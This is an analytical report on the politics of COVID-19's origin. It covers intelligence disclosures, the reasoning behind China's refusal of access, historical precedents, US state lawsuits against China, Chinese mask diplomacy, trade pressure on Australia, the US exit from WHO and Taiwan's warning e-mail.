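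On 18 June 2026, her last day as director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard released declassified documents. She said they showed that Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US infectious-disease institute, had funded dangerous research at the Wuhan institute and lied to Congress, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Fauci has denied wrongdoing, according to South Asian Herald. In *Press Releases 2026* (ODNI, 2026), Gabbard's office described the research as "now widely viewed" as the source of a leak, a claim that goes well beyond the agencies' published assessments. One of the documents was a 2020 assessment by analysts at Lawrence Livermore, a US government laboratory, who found that the Wuhan institute had the capabilities for such an accident but did not conclude that one had happened, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan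 lab's conditions were ripe*.

American officials also have something to lose if the virus came from a laboratory, because of the dispute over funding. Congress has twice ordered the release of intelligence on the virus's origin, but agencies have blacked out substantial parts of what they published, according to the campaign group U.S. Right to Know in *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. China can cite these redactions when the United States demands openness.

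### What does a refusal prove?

Nearly all the patient samples, market records and laboratory notebooks are in China, and no court or agency can order China to hand them over, as a judge could order a defendant to do in a lawsuit. A government that found proof of its own responsibility would face claims for compensation, possible sanctions and disgrace at home. It would also gain less from honesty than a government reporting a new outbreak, because the disclosure would come too late to stop the disease from spreading.

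An innocent government might also refuse an inspection. Laboratories hold secrets unrelated to COVID-19, officials fear for their careers, and allowing one inspection sets a precedent. Even an animal origin would embarrass China, which promised after SARS to control its wildlife trade.

Many people in Washington nevertheless take the refusal as a confession. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, shows how little it should count. Let "guilty" mean that a laboratory accident caused the pandemic, and suppose an observer starts with even odds. Suppose also that a secretive government would refuse access 95 per cent of the time if guilty and 80 per cent of the time if innocent. Then

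P(guilty, given refusal) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.475 / 0.875 ≈ 0.54

The refusal raises the observer's estimate of the probability of guilt from 50 per cent to about 54. If the government were normally open, and would refuse only 20 per cent of the time when innocent, the same refusal would raise the estimate to 83 per cent. People who read Beijing's silence as guilt are in effect giving it the weight it would have if the government were normally open.

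The 80 per cent is an assumption, but the SARS outbreak gives some support for a high number. China hid its scale for months in 2002–03, even though that virus came from animals.

Beijing's refusal to open its records also fails to bring the two sides together. Suppose a guilty government would open its records 5 per cent of the time and an innocent one 20 per cent. After a refusal, an American official who had put the probability of guilt at 80 per cent would raise it to 83, and a Chinese scientist who had put it at 20 per cent would raise it to 23. Opening the records would be much stronger evidence. It would lower a 50 per cent probability of guilt to 20 per cent, even before anyone read them. If the laboratories are innocent, Beijing's secrecy has harmed it considerably.

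### Sverdlovsk and Haiti

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city with a military biology facility, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American agencies suspected a leak from the facility, which would have been evidence that Moscow was violating the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. The KGB seized hospital records. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the tainted meat explanation to American scientists, and some of the Americans found it plausible.

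The dispute ended only after the Soviet Union collapsed. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible, and a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was able to interview families in the city. In 1994 the team showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility. Local pathologists had hidden tissue samples from the KGB, and the medical evidence would have been much weaker without those samples.

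In Haiti, the United Nations was suspected of introducing cholera. The disease appeared in October 2010 near a camp of UN peacekeepers from Nepal, where it was circulating, and it killed nearly 10,000 people over the following years. The UN could not block access to the evidence, because outside scientists could study the patients, the polluted river and the bacteria. By the end of 2011, genetic studies had matched the Haitian strain to Nepalese ones.

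The UN took much longer to admit its role. It rejected the victims' claims for compensation in 2013, and an American appeals court upheld the UN's immunity in August 2016. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised that December for not having done enough, but accepted no legal responsibility. The UN then raised only a small part of the $400 million it had proposed for Haiti.

COVID-19 resembles Sverdlovsk more than Haiti, since one government controls most of the evidence. But a change of government might not help as much, because some of the evidence may no longer exist. Chinese officials confirmed in May 2020 that they had told some laboratories to destroy early samples, and said this was for safety reasons.

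### Suing China

Since March 2020, plaintiffs have filed almost 30 lawsuits over COVID-19 against China and Chinese institutions in American courts. Courts have dismissed many of them because foreign states are generally immune from such suits. Missouri, which sued in April 2020, got further than most. A federal judge at first dismissed the whole case, but an appeals court revived one claim, that China had hoarded protective equipment. The court ruled that hoarding is a commercial activity and so falls under an exception to immunity.

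Missouri won by default in March 2025 because no Chinese defendant appeared in court. Its expert had estimated that the state would lose more than $8 billion in tax revenue between 2020 and 2051, and the court tripled that under antitrust law to about $24 billion. Mississippi won a similar judgment for more than $25 billion in November. Both rulings were about masks and gloves, and neither depended on where the virus came from.

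Missouri says it will seize Chinese-owned property, including farmland. In Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025), the law professor William Dodge explains why this will almost certainly fail. The state can take only property that the defendants themselves own and that they used for the activity at issue, which was hoarding masks. That excludes farms owned by other Chinese companies, and it excludes treasury bonds, which were not used for hoarding.

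The attempt has instead led to more litigation. In April 2025, Wuhan's city government, the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the Chinese Academy of Sciences sued Missouri for defamation in a Wuhan court. Dodge suspects their motives are largely political, as Missouri's were, since each side can tell its story in a courtroom where the other does not appear. He also warns in *China's Covid Countersuit*, on Transnational Litigation Blog, that Beijing could retaliate against American property in China if Missouri seized Chinese state assets.

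On 31 August 2026 the government of Hubei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences changed tactics and asked the Missouri court to void its judgment. Their American lawyers argued that the judgment interfered with foreign affairs and that Missouri had not shown that any defendant broke a contract to ship equipment. The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to China's government, reported in *湖北聘美律所挑战疫情赔偿判决 密苏里州回应* (2026) that Missouri replied that the request came too late. In November the Wuhan court announced it had accepted the defamation case. The plaintiffs want a public apology and about $53 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri* (2026).

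These lawsuits make disclosure look more dangerous even if no plaintiff ever collects damages. Missouri's evidence included a Wuhan professor's statement about a patient in September 2019, so Chinese officials have reason to fear that whatever they give scientists will be used in an American court.

### Would an early inquiry without blame have helped?

Air-crash investigators work under a rule that might have eased that fear. Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, makes preventing accidents the sole purpose of an investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. The country where the aircraft crashed normally leads the investigation, and the countries that registered or built the aircraft can take part.

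A team working under similar terms in Wuhan in January 2020 could have traced the market's suppliers and tested animals on their farms. It could also have tested laboratory workers for antibodies while infection was still rare in the city. A few months later, a positive test would have been much weaker evidence of a laboratory infection, because a worker could have caught the virus anywhere in Wuhan.

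But China would have had to let the team in, and it was keeping foreign experts waiting before anyone had sued. A promise not to assign blame would have removed the legal risk, but it would not have protected officials' careers or the party's reputation. Iran's conduct after its forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner that same month is also discouraging. Iran led the inquiry, as the aviation rules allow, but the flight recorders took six months to reach experts in France, and Ukraine and Canada rejected Iran's final report.

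Critics also object that such an inquiry removes accountability. They argue that if careless research caused a pandemic that killed millions, the bereaved deserve more than a safety report, and that laboratories might take fewer precautions if nobody was held responsible. Haiti's experience partly supports this objection. In 2011 the UN's own panel traced the cholera to sewage in the river but declined to blame anyone, and the victims never got the compensation they had asked for.

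The aviation rules partly answer the objection because they separate the safety investigation from the courts without granting anyone immunity, so prosecutors can still bring charges on evidence they gather themselves. Victims of COVID-19 would also have given up little in practice, because the lawsuits have produced no finding on the source and almost no prospect of payment. On balance, an early no-fault inquiry was worth offering, though it would probably have revealed more about the market than about the laboratories, where officials had more to hide and could hide it more easily.

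## Did China's medical aid, combative messaging and trade pressure win it influence?

China's government opposed an independent inquiry into the source of the virus but still wanted foreigners to approve of how it had handled the outbreak. In 2020 it donated and sold huge quantities of medical supplies, while some of its diplomats publicly attacked foreign critics. It also restricted imports from Australia, which had called for an inquiry. The supplies earned China some goodwill, but the attacks earned it little or none. The trade restrictions hurt several Australian industries without changing Australia's main policies.

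### Who received the masks

China exported 224.2 billion masks between March and December 2020, including 65 billion for medical use, according to *China exports over 224 billion masks to assist global COVID-19 fight* (2021) by Xinhua, a state news agency. Most were ordinary sales, though Xinhua presented them all as help for the world. Bloomberg's *China Made 40 Face Masks for Every Person Around the World* (2021) put their value at $52 billion, about 2 per cent of China's exports in 2020. The publicised shipments, whether gifts or sales, are commonly called mask diplomacy.

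The economist Andreas Fuchs and colleagues studied China's exports of medical goods in March and April 2020 using Chinese customs records, which list gifts separately from sales. They summarised their results in VoxEU's *China's mask diplomacy*. They compared what different Chinese provinces sent to the same country. Italy's need for masks, for example, cannot explain why one province sent it more than another did. The researchers also allowed for how much each province normally exported.

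They found that existing ties mattered a great deal. A province gave more than twice as much to countries where it or one of its cities had a formal sister relationship. Countries whose companies had invested in a province received more gifts and bought more from it. China also sent more to countries that had given it aid in January and February. In *Mask wars*, a later paper on masks alone, Fuchs, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) found that sister-city ties also seem to have reduced the early price increases.

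Medical need explains only some of China's donations. The China Story's *Mask Diplomacy* quotes China's ambassador to Italy as saying in April 2020 that "there is no geopolitics of masks", only concern for life and friendship between the two countries. His account fits fairly well with China's gifts to countries that had earlier donated to it, and some of the main recipients, such as Italy and Luxembourg, had severe early outbreaks. But need does not explain the large gifts to Ethiopia and Hungary. Soula and colleagues (2020) counted 70 prominent donations to 27 European countries in five weeks and also concluded that infection rates alone could not explain who received them.

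### Gratitude in Italy and Serbia

Chinese aid made a strong impression in Italy because it arrived while the country's request to the EU was still unanswered. When the first plane landed in March with doctors, masks and 40 ventilators, Foreign Minister Luigi Di Maio showed the video live on Facebook. "This is what we call solidarity," he said, according to The Irish Times' *Italians look at aid from China*. *China, Italy and COVID-19*, from the Italian institute IAI, attributes the campaign's success to the lack of other help and to China's skill at promoting its aid.

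The share of Italians who regarded China as a friend rose from 10 per cent in January to 52 per cent in the spring, according to SWG polling cited by Freedom House (2020). CGTN's *Polls show 52% of Italians view China as a friendly country* (2020) reported that only 17 per cent regarded the United States as a friend, and that 36 per cent wanted closer ties with China in future, compared with 30 per cent for the United States. Some of the gratitude online was fake, as bots had produced 37 per cent of the tweets with the hashtag "#GrazieCina" ("thank you China"), according to Freedom House.

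The goodwill did not last long. By that summer most Italians had an unfavourable view of China, although the pollsters had asked a different question, which may account for some of the change. Italy did not become a lasting political ally either, and left the Belt and Road Initiative, China's infrastructure programme, in December 2023. *How 'mask diplomacy' helps cultivate a positive image of China abroad*, published in The Loop, reports a similarly short-lived improvement in foreign press coverage of China after its aid arrived, including in articles that did not mention the aid.

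Serbia's president, Aleksandar Vučić, praised China even more effusively. Serbia is outside the EU, so EU exports to it were subject to permits, and in mid-March Vučić called European solidarity a fairy tale. When Chinese doctors arrived later that month, he kissed the Chinese flag. The EU then offered Serbia €93 million to respond to the pandemic but received far less public thanks. Serbia has stayed close to Beijing, but it was already close before 2020, so it is hard to know how much difference the aid made.

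### Faulty goods and requests for praise

Defective supplies undid some of the effect of China's medical aid. In late March 2020 the Dutch health ministry recalled 600,000 Chinese masks because they did not fit properly and their filters did not work. Spain returned tens of thousands of Chinese rapid tests that missed most infections. Both governments had bought these goods, and the Chinese embassy in Madrid pointed out that the manufacturer of the tests had no Chinese licence and had supplied none of China's donations. News reports still presented both cases as failures of Chinese aid. China tightened its export checks within days.

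Some Chinese officials also asked for praise. Germany's interior ministry confirmed in April 2020 that Chinese diplomats had encouraged German officials to comment positively in public on China's handling of the virus. The ministry said the government had not complied, and China denied the reports. The Chinese consulate in Chicago sent the president of Wisconsin's state senate a draft resolution praising China's response, and he refused with a one-word reply, "Nuts".

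Fuchs and colleagues point out that Beijing asked the EU to be discreet when it sent supplies to Hubei in early 2020. European officials who had kept quiet about their gifts were then annoyed to see China publicise its own so heavily.

### The wolf warriors

Wolf-warrior diplomacy, named after a popular 2017 Chinese action film, is the combative public style of some Chinese diplomats. Pan (2024), in *Chinese “Wolf Warrior” Diplomacy and Foreign Public Opinion*, contrasts it with Chinese diplomats' earlier reserve. Only about 5 per cent of their Twitter posts attacked other countries in this way, but those posts got most of the attention.

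In April 2020 the Chinese embassy in Paris published an essay claiming that French care-home workers had abandoned their posts and left residents to die of hunger and disease. France's foreign minister summoned the ambassador in protest. In November Zhao Lijian, the spokesman who had suggested that the US army brought the virus to Wuhan, tweeted a fabricated image of an Australian soldier holding a knife to an Afghan child's throat. An official Australian inquiry had just found credible evidence that Australian soldiers had murdered Afghan prisoners and civilians. Australia's prime minister, Scott Morrison, demanded an apology, and China's foreign ministry replied that Australia should be ashamed of the killings.

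Chinese officials said they were defending their country against insults. Le Yucheng, a vice foreign minister, called the wolf-warrior label a "discourse trap" meant to stop China from answering back. Nationalists at home also admired diplomats who stood up to foreigners, so a diplomat could gain from a tweet even if it did China no good abroad.

China also applied pressure in private. EU officials delayed and then softened a report on pandemic disinformation because they feared Beijing's reaction, according to Apuzzo's *Pressured by China, E.U. Softens Report on Covid-19 Disinformation* (2020). The officials removed a reference to China's "global disinformation" campaign and a passage about false claims against France, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Pressure from China causes EU to tone down report*. The same article cites a *Financial Times* report that China had complained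 at least three times.

Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief, admitted that China had applied pressure but denied that it had worked. He told the European Parliament that the newspaper had compared a report for internal use with a separate public one, according to Local 10's *Top European Union diplomat denies bowing to China pressure* (2020). Based on the leaked emails in Apuzzo's story, worry about China probably affected the text. But Beijing gained little from the changes, because the leak drew far more attention to Chinese disinformation than a routine EU report would have.

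### Do friendly messages work better?

In a 2020 experiment in India, political scientists randomly assigned 4,677 people to read one of three sets of five real tweets. One set, from China's ambassador and foreign ministry, was friendly and included news of Chinese donations. Another, partly by Zhao, was combative and attacked the United States as a threat to world peace. The third was about entertainment.

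The friendly tweets improved people's views of China's government and its response to COVID-19, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move a typical person past about 4 per cent of the other respondents. The combative tweets had no measurable effect on opinions of either China or the United States.

Between the two rounds of the survey, Chinese and Indian soldiers fought on the border and at least 20 Indians died. Surprisingly, the friendly tweets still helped China after the clash. The combative ones now backfired, making people think worse of the Chinese people and better of Americans. This last result is more tentative because the study was not planned around a crisis. The sample was also mostly young people who used the internet in English.

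Later experiments in East Asia found a clearer backlash. Researchers showed more than 6,000 people in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan either neutral posts about China or combative ones that praised China and criticised the United States. The combative posts lowered opinions of China in all three places, most of all in South Korea, according to Waseda University's *Impact of China’s “Wolf Warrior Diplomacy” on Public Opinion in East Asia* (2026). Participants were also reluctant to share them. In an experiment with Americans, however, tweets by Chinese diplomats improved attitudes to China.

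These experiments measure people's reactions within minutes of seeing a handful of posts, so they cannot show how months of news about China affected opinion. Together, though, they suggest that attacking rivals does not help and may backfire.

### What the polls found

Pew Research Center's *Unfavorable Views of China Reach Historic Highs in Many Countries* (2020) found that most people in each of the 14 rich countries surveyed between June and August 2020 had an unfavourable view of China. In Australia the share was 81 per cent, up 24 points in a year, and in Britain it rose by 19 points to about three quarters.

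The pandemic probably explains much of the change. Across the 14 countries, a median of 61 per cent said China had handled the outbreak badly, and people who thought so were much more likely to dislike China. In Italy 82 per cent of them had an unfavourable view, compared with 41 per cent of those who thought China had done well. But people who already disliked China may also have judged its response more harshly. In several countries, including South Korea and Sweden, opinion of China had already hit a record low in 2019.

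The United States did not benefit from China's loss of standing. A median of 84 per cent thought it had handled the pandemic badly, and even fewer people had confidence in Trump than in Xi.

Opinion of China has since recovered in many countries. Pew Research Center's *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally*, based on surveys in 37 countries in early 2026, found that a median of 51 per cent had a favourable view of China. Italy was also at 51 per cent, up from 31 per cent in 2022. People in 25 of the countries saw China more positively than the United States, mainly because their opinion of the United States had worsened. The recovery came years after China sent masks abroad, so it is poor evidence that mask diplomacy worked. But views were much more favourable in poorer countries, which the 2020 survey left out, and aid may have done more to improve China's image there.

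### Australia asks for an inquiry

On 19 April 2020 Australia's foreign minister, Marise Payne, called for an independent inquiry into the source of the virus. Prime Minister Scott Morrison lobbied other leaders and suggested giving WHO powers like those of weapons inspectors. China's foreign ministry dismissed the proposal as "political manoeuvring".

A week later a reporter from the *Australian Financial Review* asked the Chinese ambassador, Cheng Jingye, whether China would stop buying Australian iron ore, coal and gas if Australia persisted. Cheng replied that Chinese tourists might reconsider visiting and parents might send their children to study elsewhere. He added that ordinary people might ask "why they should drink Australian wine or eat Australian beef".

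Rappler, a Philippine news site, called this a thinly veiled threat. Payne warned China against "economic coercion", according to Reuters' *Australia warns China against using economic coercion*. In *Who Would Be a Chinese Ambassador?*, the former Australian diplomat Jocelyn Chey defended Cheng, arguing that he had foolishly answered a leading question but never mentioned an official boycott. CGTN's *Chinese envoy calls on Australia to stop political games* (2020) reported that Cheng told the head of Australia's foreign ministry that the inquiry was a political manoeuvre. Cheng's original remarks alone could be read either way, but China restricted Australian beef within a month and wine by the end of the year.

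The table shows the main measures. Most of the details come from Adams and Wickes's *Standing up to Chinese economic coercion* and an appendix to *Trade and assistance review 2021-22* (2023) by the Productivity Commission, an Australian government advisory body.

| Product | Start | What China did | Sales by 2022 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barley | May 2020 | Duties totalling 80.5% | Other buyers took more than China had | August 2023 |
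| Beef | May 2020 | Ban on some abattoirs | Fell mainly because of an earlier drought | In stages to December 2024 |
| Cotton | October 2020 | Order to mills to stop buying | Other buyers took more than China had | Eased from 2023 |
| Wine | November 2020 | Duties of 107–212%, later up to 218% | Only partly replaced | March 2024 |
| Lobster | November 2020 | Extra inspections | Only partly replaced | December 2024 |
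| Timber | November 2020 | Ban on logs from some areas | Only partly replaced | May 2023 |
| Coal | November 2020 | Unofficial ban | Other buyers took 35 of 93 million lost tonnes | From January 2023 |

Chinese officials gave a technical reason for nearly every measure, such as pests in timber or faulty labels on beef. For barley and wine, they alleged dumping, or selling abroad at unfairly low prices. The barley investigation had lasted 18 months and began well before the pandemic, so Australia's call for a COVID-19 inquiry cannot be why China opened it.

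The timing of the other measures still suggests political motives, and Chinese diplomats more or less confirmed this. In November 2020 the embassy gave Australian journalists a list of 14 grievances, including the call for an inquiry, Australia's ban on the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, its laws against foreign interference and its blocking of Chinese investments. Australia's conduct over the virus was therefore one of several causes, and perhaps the one that turned a long quarrel into a trade dispute.

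China also accused Australia of double standards. Its foreign ministry said Australia had opened 106 investigations into whether Chinese goods were unfairly priced or subsidised, while China had opened only four into Australian goods. In 2021 China took Australian duties on wind towers, railway wheels and steel sinks to the WTO, where a panel upheld several of its claims in 2024. The complaint has some merit as a point about trade law, but Australia, unlike China, had not followed its duties with restrictions on half a dozen unrelated industries at almost the same time.

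### What the restrictions cost

Economists disagree about the cost to Australia partly because they measure different things. If a winemaker loses a $100 sale to China and then sells the same wine in London for $70, the gross loss is $100 and the net loss is $30.

Adams and Wickes estimated Australia's gross loss by assuming that it would have kept its earlier share of China's imports. The estimated loss grew from A$3 billion in 2020 to A$25 billion in 2021 and A$31 billion in 2022, partly because commodity prices were rising. At 2019 prices, the lost sales were worth A$20 billion or more a year. Extra sales to other buyers replaced roughly half of the lost trade, leaving an estimated net loss of about A$11 billion in 2022, also at 2019 prices.

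The results varied a lot by industry. Barley and cotton growers found enough other buyers but lost the higher prices China had paid. Rock lobster exporters sent about 96 per cent of their catch to China in 2019. Many later sold to Hong Kong and Taiwan, where traders apparently resold much of the lobster to China. China took about 40 per cent of Australia's wine exports before it imposed duties on them, according to the Australian trade minister's *Interview with Nadia Daly, ABC the Business*. Tan's *China-Australia relations* cites a forecast that the duties would cost the wine industry up to A$2.4 billion over five years.

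The Productivity Commission found hardly any damage to the Australian economy as a whole. It used a model of world trade to simulate Australia selling no coal, wine, cotton, timber or seafood to China. In the simulation, Australia's exports to China fell by 6.7 per cent, but its exports to other countries rose by 2.2 per cent and its total exports fell by only 0.2 per cent. GDP fell by 0.009 per cent.

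A net loss of A$11 billion is about half a per cent of Australia's GDP. The two estimates look far apart partly because lost exports are not the same as lost income. A mine that digs less coal also spends less on fuel and wages, and its workers can produce something else. The model assumes that they eventually do, and it leaves out the cost of finding new jobs and customers. It is therefore of little use for estimating a lobster fisher's income in 2021, but it is probably the better guide to the long-term effect on the country.

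Adams and Wickes think Australia was lucky, because the average price of its coal exports outside China rose from A$165 a tonne in 2019 to A$418 in 2022. But Roland Rajah, an economist at the Lowy Institute in Sydney, argues that the small cost to Australia was predictable because China chose goods it could easily buy elsewhere. If China buys coal from Indonesia instead of Australia, Indonesia's old customers need a new supplier and can turn to Australia.

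Both explanations are partly right. The reshuffling of buyers does not depend on luck, but high prices made it much less painful. China also left out iron ore, Australia's largest export, because Chinese steel mills could not easily replace it. A country whose exports to China have few other buyers would be in a much weaker position.

### Did China get what it wanted?

Rajah concludes that the pressure did not force the substantive policy changes Beijing wanted. Australia kept its ban on Huawei and did not withdraw its call for an inquiry. The World Health Assembly adopted a compromise resolution just as the barley duties took effect. In 2021 Australia joined the United States and Britain in AUKUS, a defence pact aimed largely at countering China.

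China began to lift its measures after Australians elected a new government in May 2022. The new ministers spoke more politely about China but kept most of the old policies. They also suspended Australia's WTO complaints over barley and wine while China reviewed its duties, which spared China possible rulings against it. These were small gains for a campaign that coincided with the collapse of China's reputation in Australia. Adams and Wickes note that public suspicion of China limited the concessions any Australian government could make.

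There is little sign that China's treatment of Australia stopped other governments from demanding answers about the virus. In March 2021, 14 governments, including Australia's, criticised the joint report by WHO's international team and Chinese experts. That June, the leaders of the G7 called for a further study, including work in China. Some governments may have been more cautious because of what happened to Australia. New Zealand, which sells more than a quarter of its goods exports to China, did not sign the March statement and said its scientists needed time to study the report. That could have been ordinary prudence, but a small exporter had good reason to avoid the same treatment. Joining a group was much safer than making the demand alone, because retaliating against 14 governments would have cost China far more than retaliating against one.

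## Why did the United States leave WHO, and why was Taiwan kept out?

On 18 May 2020, the first day of the World Health Assembly that called for an evaluation of the pandemic response, Trump published a letter threatening to take the United States out of WHO, which he has since tried to do twice. He accused WHO of deferring to China and cited, among other evidence, an e-mail from Taiwan, a self-governing island of about 23 million people. China claims Taiwan as its territory and has kept it out of the Assembly since 2017.

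### Two attempts to leave

Trump began complaining in late March 2020 that WHO had sided with China, according to *Trump Administration Submits Notice of U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* (2020). On 14 April he halted American funding while officials reviewed WHO's conduct. In a letter to WHO, he gave it 30 days to commit to "major substantive improvements" but did not specify them. When reporters asked WHO's emergencies chief, Michael Ryan, what the United States wanted, he suggested they ask the US government, according to NPR's *Fact-Checking And Assessing Trump's Letter Of Rebuke To WHO* (2020).

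On 29 May, 11 days into the 30-day period, Trump announced in a speech about measures against China that he was ending the relationship with WHO. His administration gave the UN formal notice on 6 July. A threat to leave might have won some reforms, but WHO's members would have needed more time to agree on them.

The notice would have taken effect a year later under terms that Congress set when the United States joined WHO in 1948. WHO's constitution has no clause on leaving, so Congress reserved the right to withdraw on one year's notice, provided that the United States met its financial obligations "in full for the Organization's current fiscal year". The Assembly accepted this unanimously, and no other member has such a right. When seven Soviet-bloc states announced their departure in 1949 and 1950, WHO treated them as inactive members and let them return a few years later for a fraction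 of their unpaid dues, according to Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?*

President Biden reversed the withdrawal on his first day in office in January 2021. Trump ordered another on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, and the UN received notice two days later. The United States stopped paying WHO, recalled its staff and declared on 22 January 2026 that it had left.

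The United States had not paid its dues for 2024 or 2025. WHO officials put the debt at $278 million, according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*. Just Security puts it at no less than $133 million, probably because it counts only the dollar portion of the dues, which WHO bills to large contributors half in dollars and half in Swiss francs. The State Department refused to pay anything before the exit, arguing that WHO's failures had already cost Americans too much.

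A Just Security article by legal scholars concludes that the United States is still a member, because Congress made payment a condition of leaving. It quotes the chairman of the Senate's foreign relations committee, who said in 1947 that withdrawal included an obligation to pay for the current year, so as not to upset WHO's finances abruptly. It is unclear whether the "current" year is the year of the notice or the year of the exit, but the distinction hardly matters while the United States refuses to pay for either.

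Other governments have mostly avoided discussing the American exit. When WHO's 34-member executive board met in February 2026, Israel was the only board member to speak about it, and wanted the discussion closed, according to AFP's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026). China was not on the board, but its representative said he was astonished by the silence and that WHO members could not "enter or exit at their will".

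In May the Assembly agreed without debate to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if about $280 million remains unpaid, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*. Gian Luca Burci, a former WHO legal counsel, called this politically and legally "consequential", because WHO can suspend only a member's vote. WHO still counts the United States as a member, although it is absent in practice. This could make it easier for the country to return under a later president, as the Soviet bloc countries did after their own absence.

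### Did WHO raise the alarm too late?

The strongest support for Trump's charge of delay comes from the Independent Panel, led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former heads of government of New Zealand and Liberia. In its main report, *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021), the panel judged that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an international emergency by 22 January 2020, eight days before Tedros declared one.

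The panel also thought WHO had been too cautious in what it told governments. WHO's practice was to report the balance of the evidence. On 14 January one of its epidemiologists warned of "limited" human-to-human transmission, but later that day WHO said there was "no clear evidence" of it. The panel argued that, with a new respiratory virus, WHO could have advised governments to assume it was spreading between people until the evidence showed otherwise.

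However, the panel put much of the blame on the IHR, which it called "a conservative instrument" that held back rapid action. It also criticised governments for doing so little in February. An alarm eight days earlier would have helped governments that were ready to act on it, but the United States lacked a reliable test and was mostly not ready.

The complaint that WHO was slow to call COVID-19 a pandemic is weaker. The IHR do not use the word, and WHO had already issued its highest level of alert on 30 January. WHO first called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March. Trump said in April that it could have done so "months earlier", but two months earlier nobody had confirmed a case outside China.

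Some of Trump's other claims were wrong. He wrote that WHO had ignored reports of the virus in early December 2019 or before, including some in *The Lancet*. The journal replied that it had published its first papers on the virus on 24 January 2020. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law at Georgetown University, agreed with Trump that China had reported late and had not shared enough virus samples. He told NPR that these were "valid critiques of China but not the World Health Organization".

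In CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), the US government also accused WHO of downplaying spread by people without symptoms and of failing to acknowledge promptly that the virus spread through the air. The second charge is fair. WHO tweeted in March 2020 that COVID-19 was not airborne, and did not clearly state until 2021 that people could catch it from the air in poorly ventilated rooms. But this mistake had no obvious connection to China, and CDC was slow to correct its own advice too.

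### Why WHO praised China

The charge that WHO deferred to China is better supported. After meeting Xi in Beijing on 28 January 2020, Tedros praised China's transparency, although Chinese police had punished people for sharing warnings and WHO staff were complaining privately about missing data. TIME's *Taiwan Says It Tried to Warn the World About Coronavirus* reports that John Mackenzie, a member of WHO's emergency committee, later called Beijing's response "reprehensible".

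WHO needs a government's consent for visits and patient data, so it risks losing whatever access it has if it criticises that government. Praising the government does it no immediate harm and may get it a visa or a set of case records. A WHO spokesman told TIME that the agency wanted to keep lines of communication open and that "publicly calling out mistakes does not help".

Money explains WHO's praise of China less well. The United States gave WHO far more than China did, so an agency that flattered its donors would have sided with Washington. François Godement, a China specialist at the Institut Montaigne in Paris, thinks UN bodies also hope for larger Chinese contributions in future. But WHO was mild with the United States too. It answered Trump's letter by saying that it had received the letter and was looking into it.

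WHO's praise for one government can mislead others. If WHO praises open and secretive governments alike, a health minister in another country can't tell from the praise which kind she is dealing with, yet she may take it as a sign that WHO has checked the facts. Lo Yi-chun, the deputy head of Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control (Taiwan CDC), told TIME that even his sceptical agency was "fifty percent trusting" of the Chinese figures because it assumed WHO had verified them. Godement said French medical authorities maintained for weeks that there was no proven risk of transmission between people, partly because WHO had repeated China's claims.

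WHO could have challenged China publicly in January 2020, as it had during SARS. It criticised China for concealment then, and in April 2003 Beijing admitted much larger case numbers and dismissed its health minister. A Chinese doctor had also exposed the cover-up, so WHO's criticism was not the only cause. If WHO wanted to stay polite in 2020, it could at least have reported China's findings, said it had not verified them, and advised governments to prepare for the worst.

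### The e-mail from Taiwan

In his letter, Trump also claimed that Taiwan had told WHO by 31 December 2019 that the virus was spreading between people, and that WHO had withheld this, "probably for political reasons". Taiwan's vice-president, Chen Chien-jen, had made a similar complaint to the *Financial Times* in March.

Lo woke at 6.30 that morning to an alert about posts from Wuhan that his media monitors had found on a Taiwanese internet forum. He had a colleague write to China's disease-control centre and to WHO's contact point under the IHR. In a four-sentence e-mail, the colleague mentioned reports of "at least seven atypical pneumonia cases" in Wuhan and said the local authorities did not believe it was SARS. The colleague added that samples were still under examination and the patients were in isolation, and asked WHO for any relevant information. The e-mail did not mention transmission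 between people.

Taiwan argues that WHO should have inferred from its email that the disease might be contagious. Taiwan CDC's *The facts regarding Taiwan's email to alert WHO to possible danger* (2020) says that people in China commonly use "atypical pneumonia" to mean SARS, and that the email's reference to isolation showed contagion was a real possibility. But it also concedes that officials "could not state directly and conclusively" that the disease was spreading between people, because Taiwan had no cases yet. Some experts told TIME that doctors assume atypical pneumonia is infectious, while others said isolating patients with an unknown disease is an ordinary precaution.

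WHO says Taiwan's e-mail arrived on 31 December, after Wuhan had announced 27 cases that afternoon, and that another country and a regional health authority also asked about the outbreak that day. The Independent Panel listed the e-mail as one of three routes by which WHO learned of the outbreak that day. Trump's version is therefore false. Taiwan has a better complaint about the reply, in which WHO said only that it had forwarded Taiwan's information to expert colleagues.

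Taiwan assumed the disease was contagious and began screening passengers on flights from Wuhan that same day. The panel later said WHO should have recommended the same precaution to everyone.

### Who may speak for Taiwan?

Taiwan attended the World Health Assembly as an observer, under the name "Chinese Taipei", from 2009 to 2016. Ma Ying-jeou, its president for most of that time, had friendly relations with Beijing. His successor, Tsai Ing-wen, refused to accept Beijing's position that Taiwan and the mainland belong to one China, and the invitations stopped in 2017.

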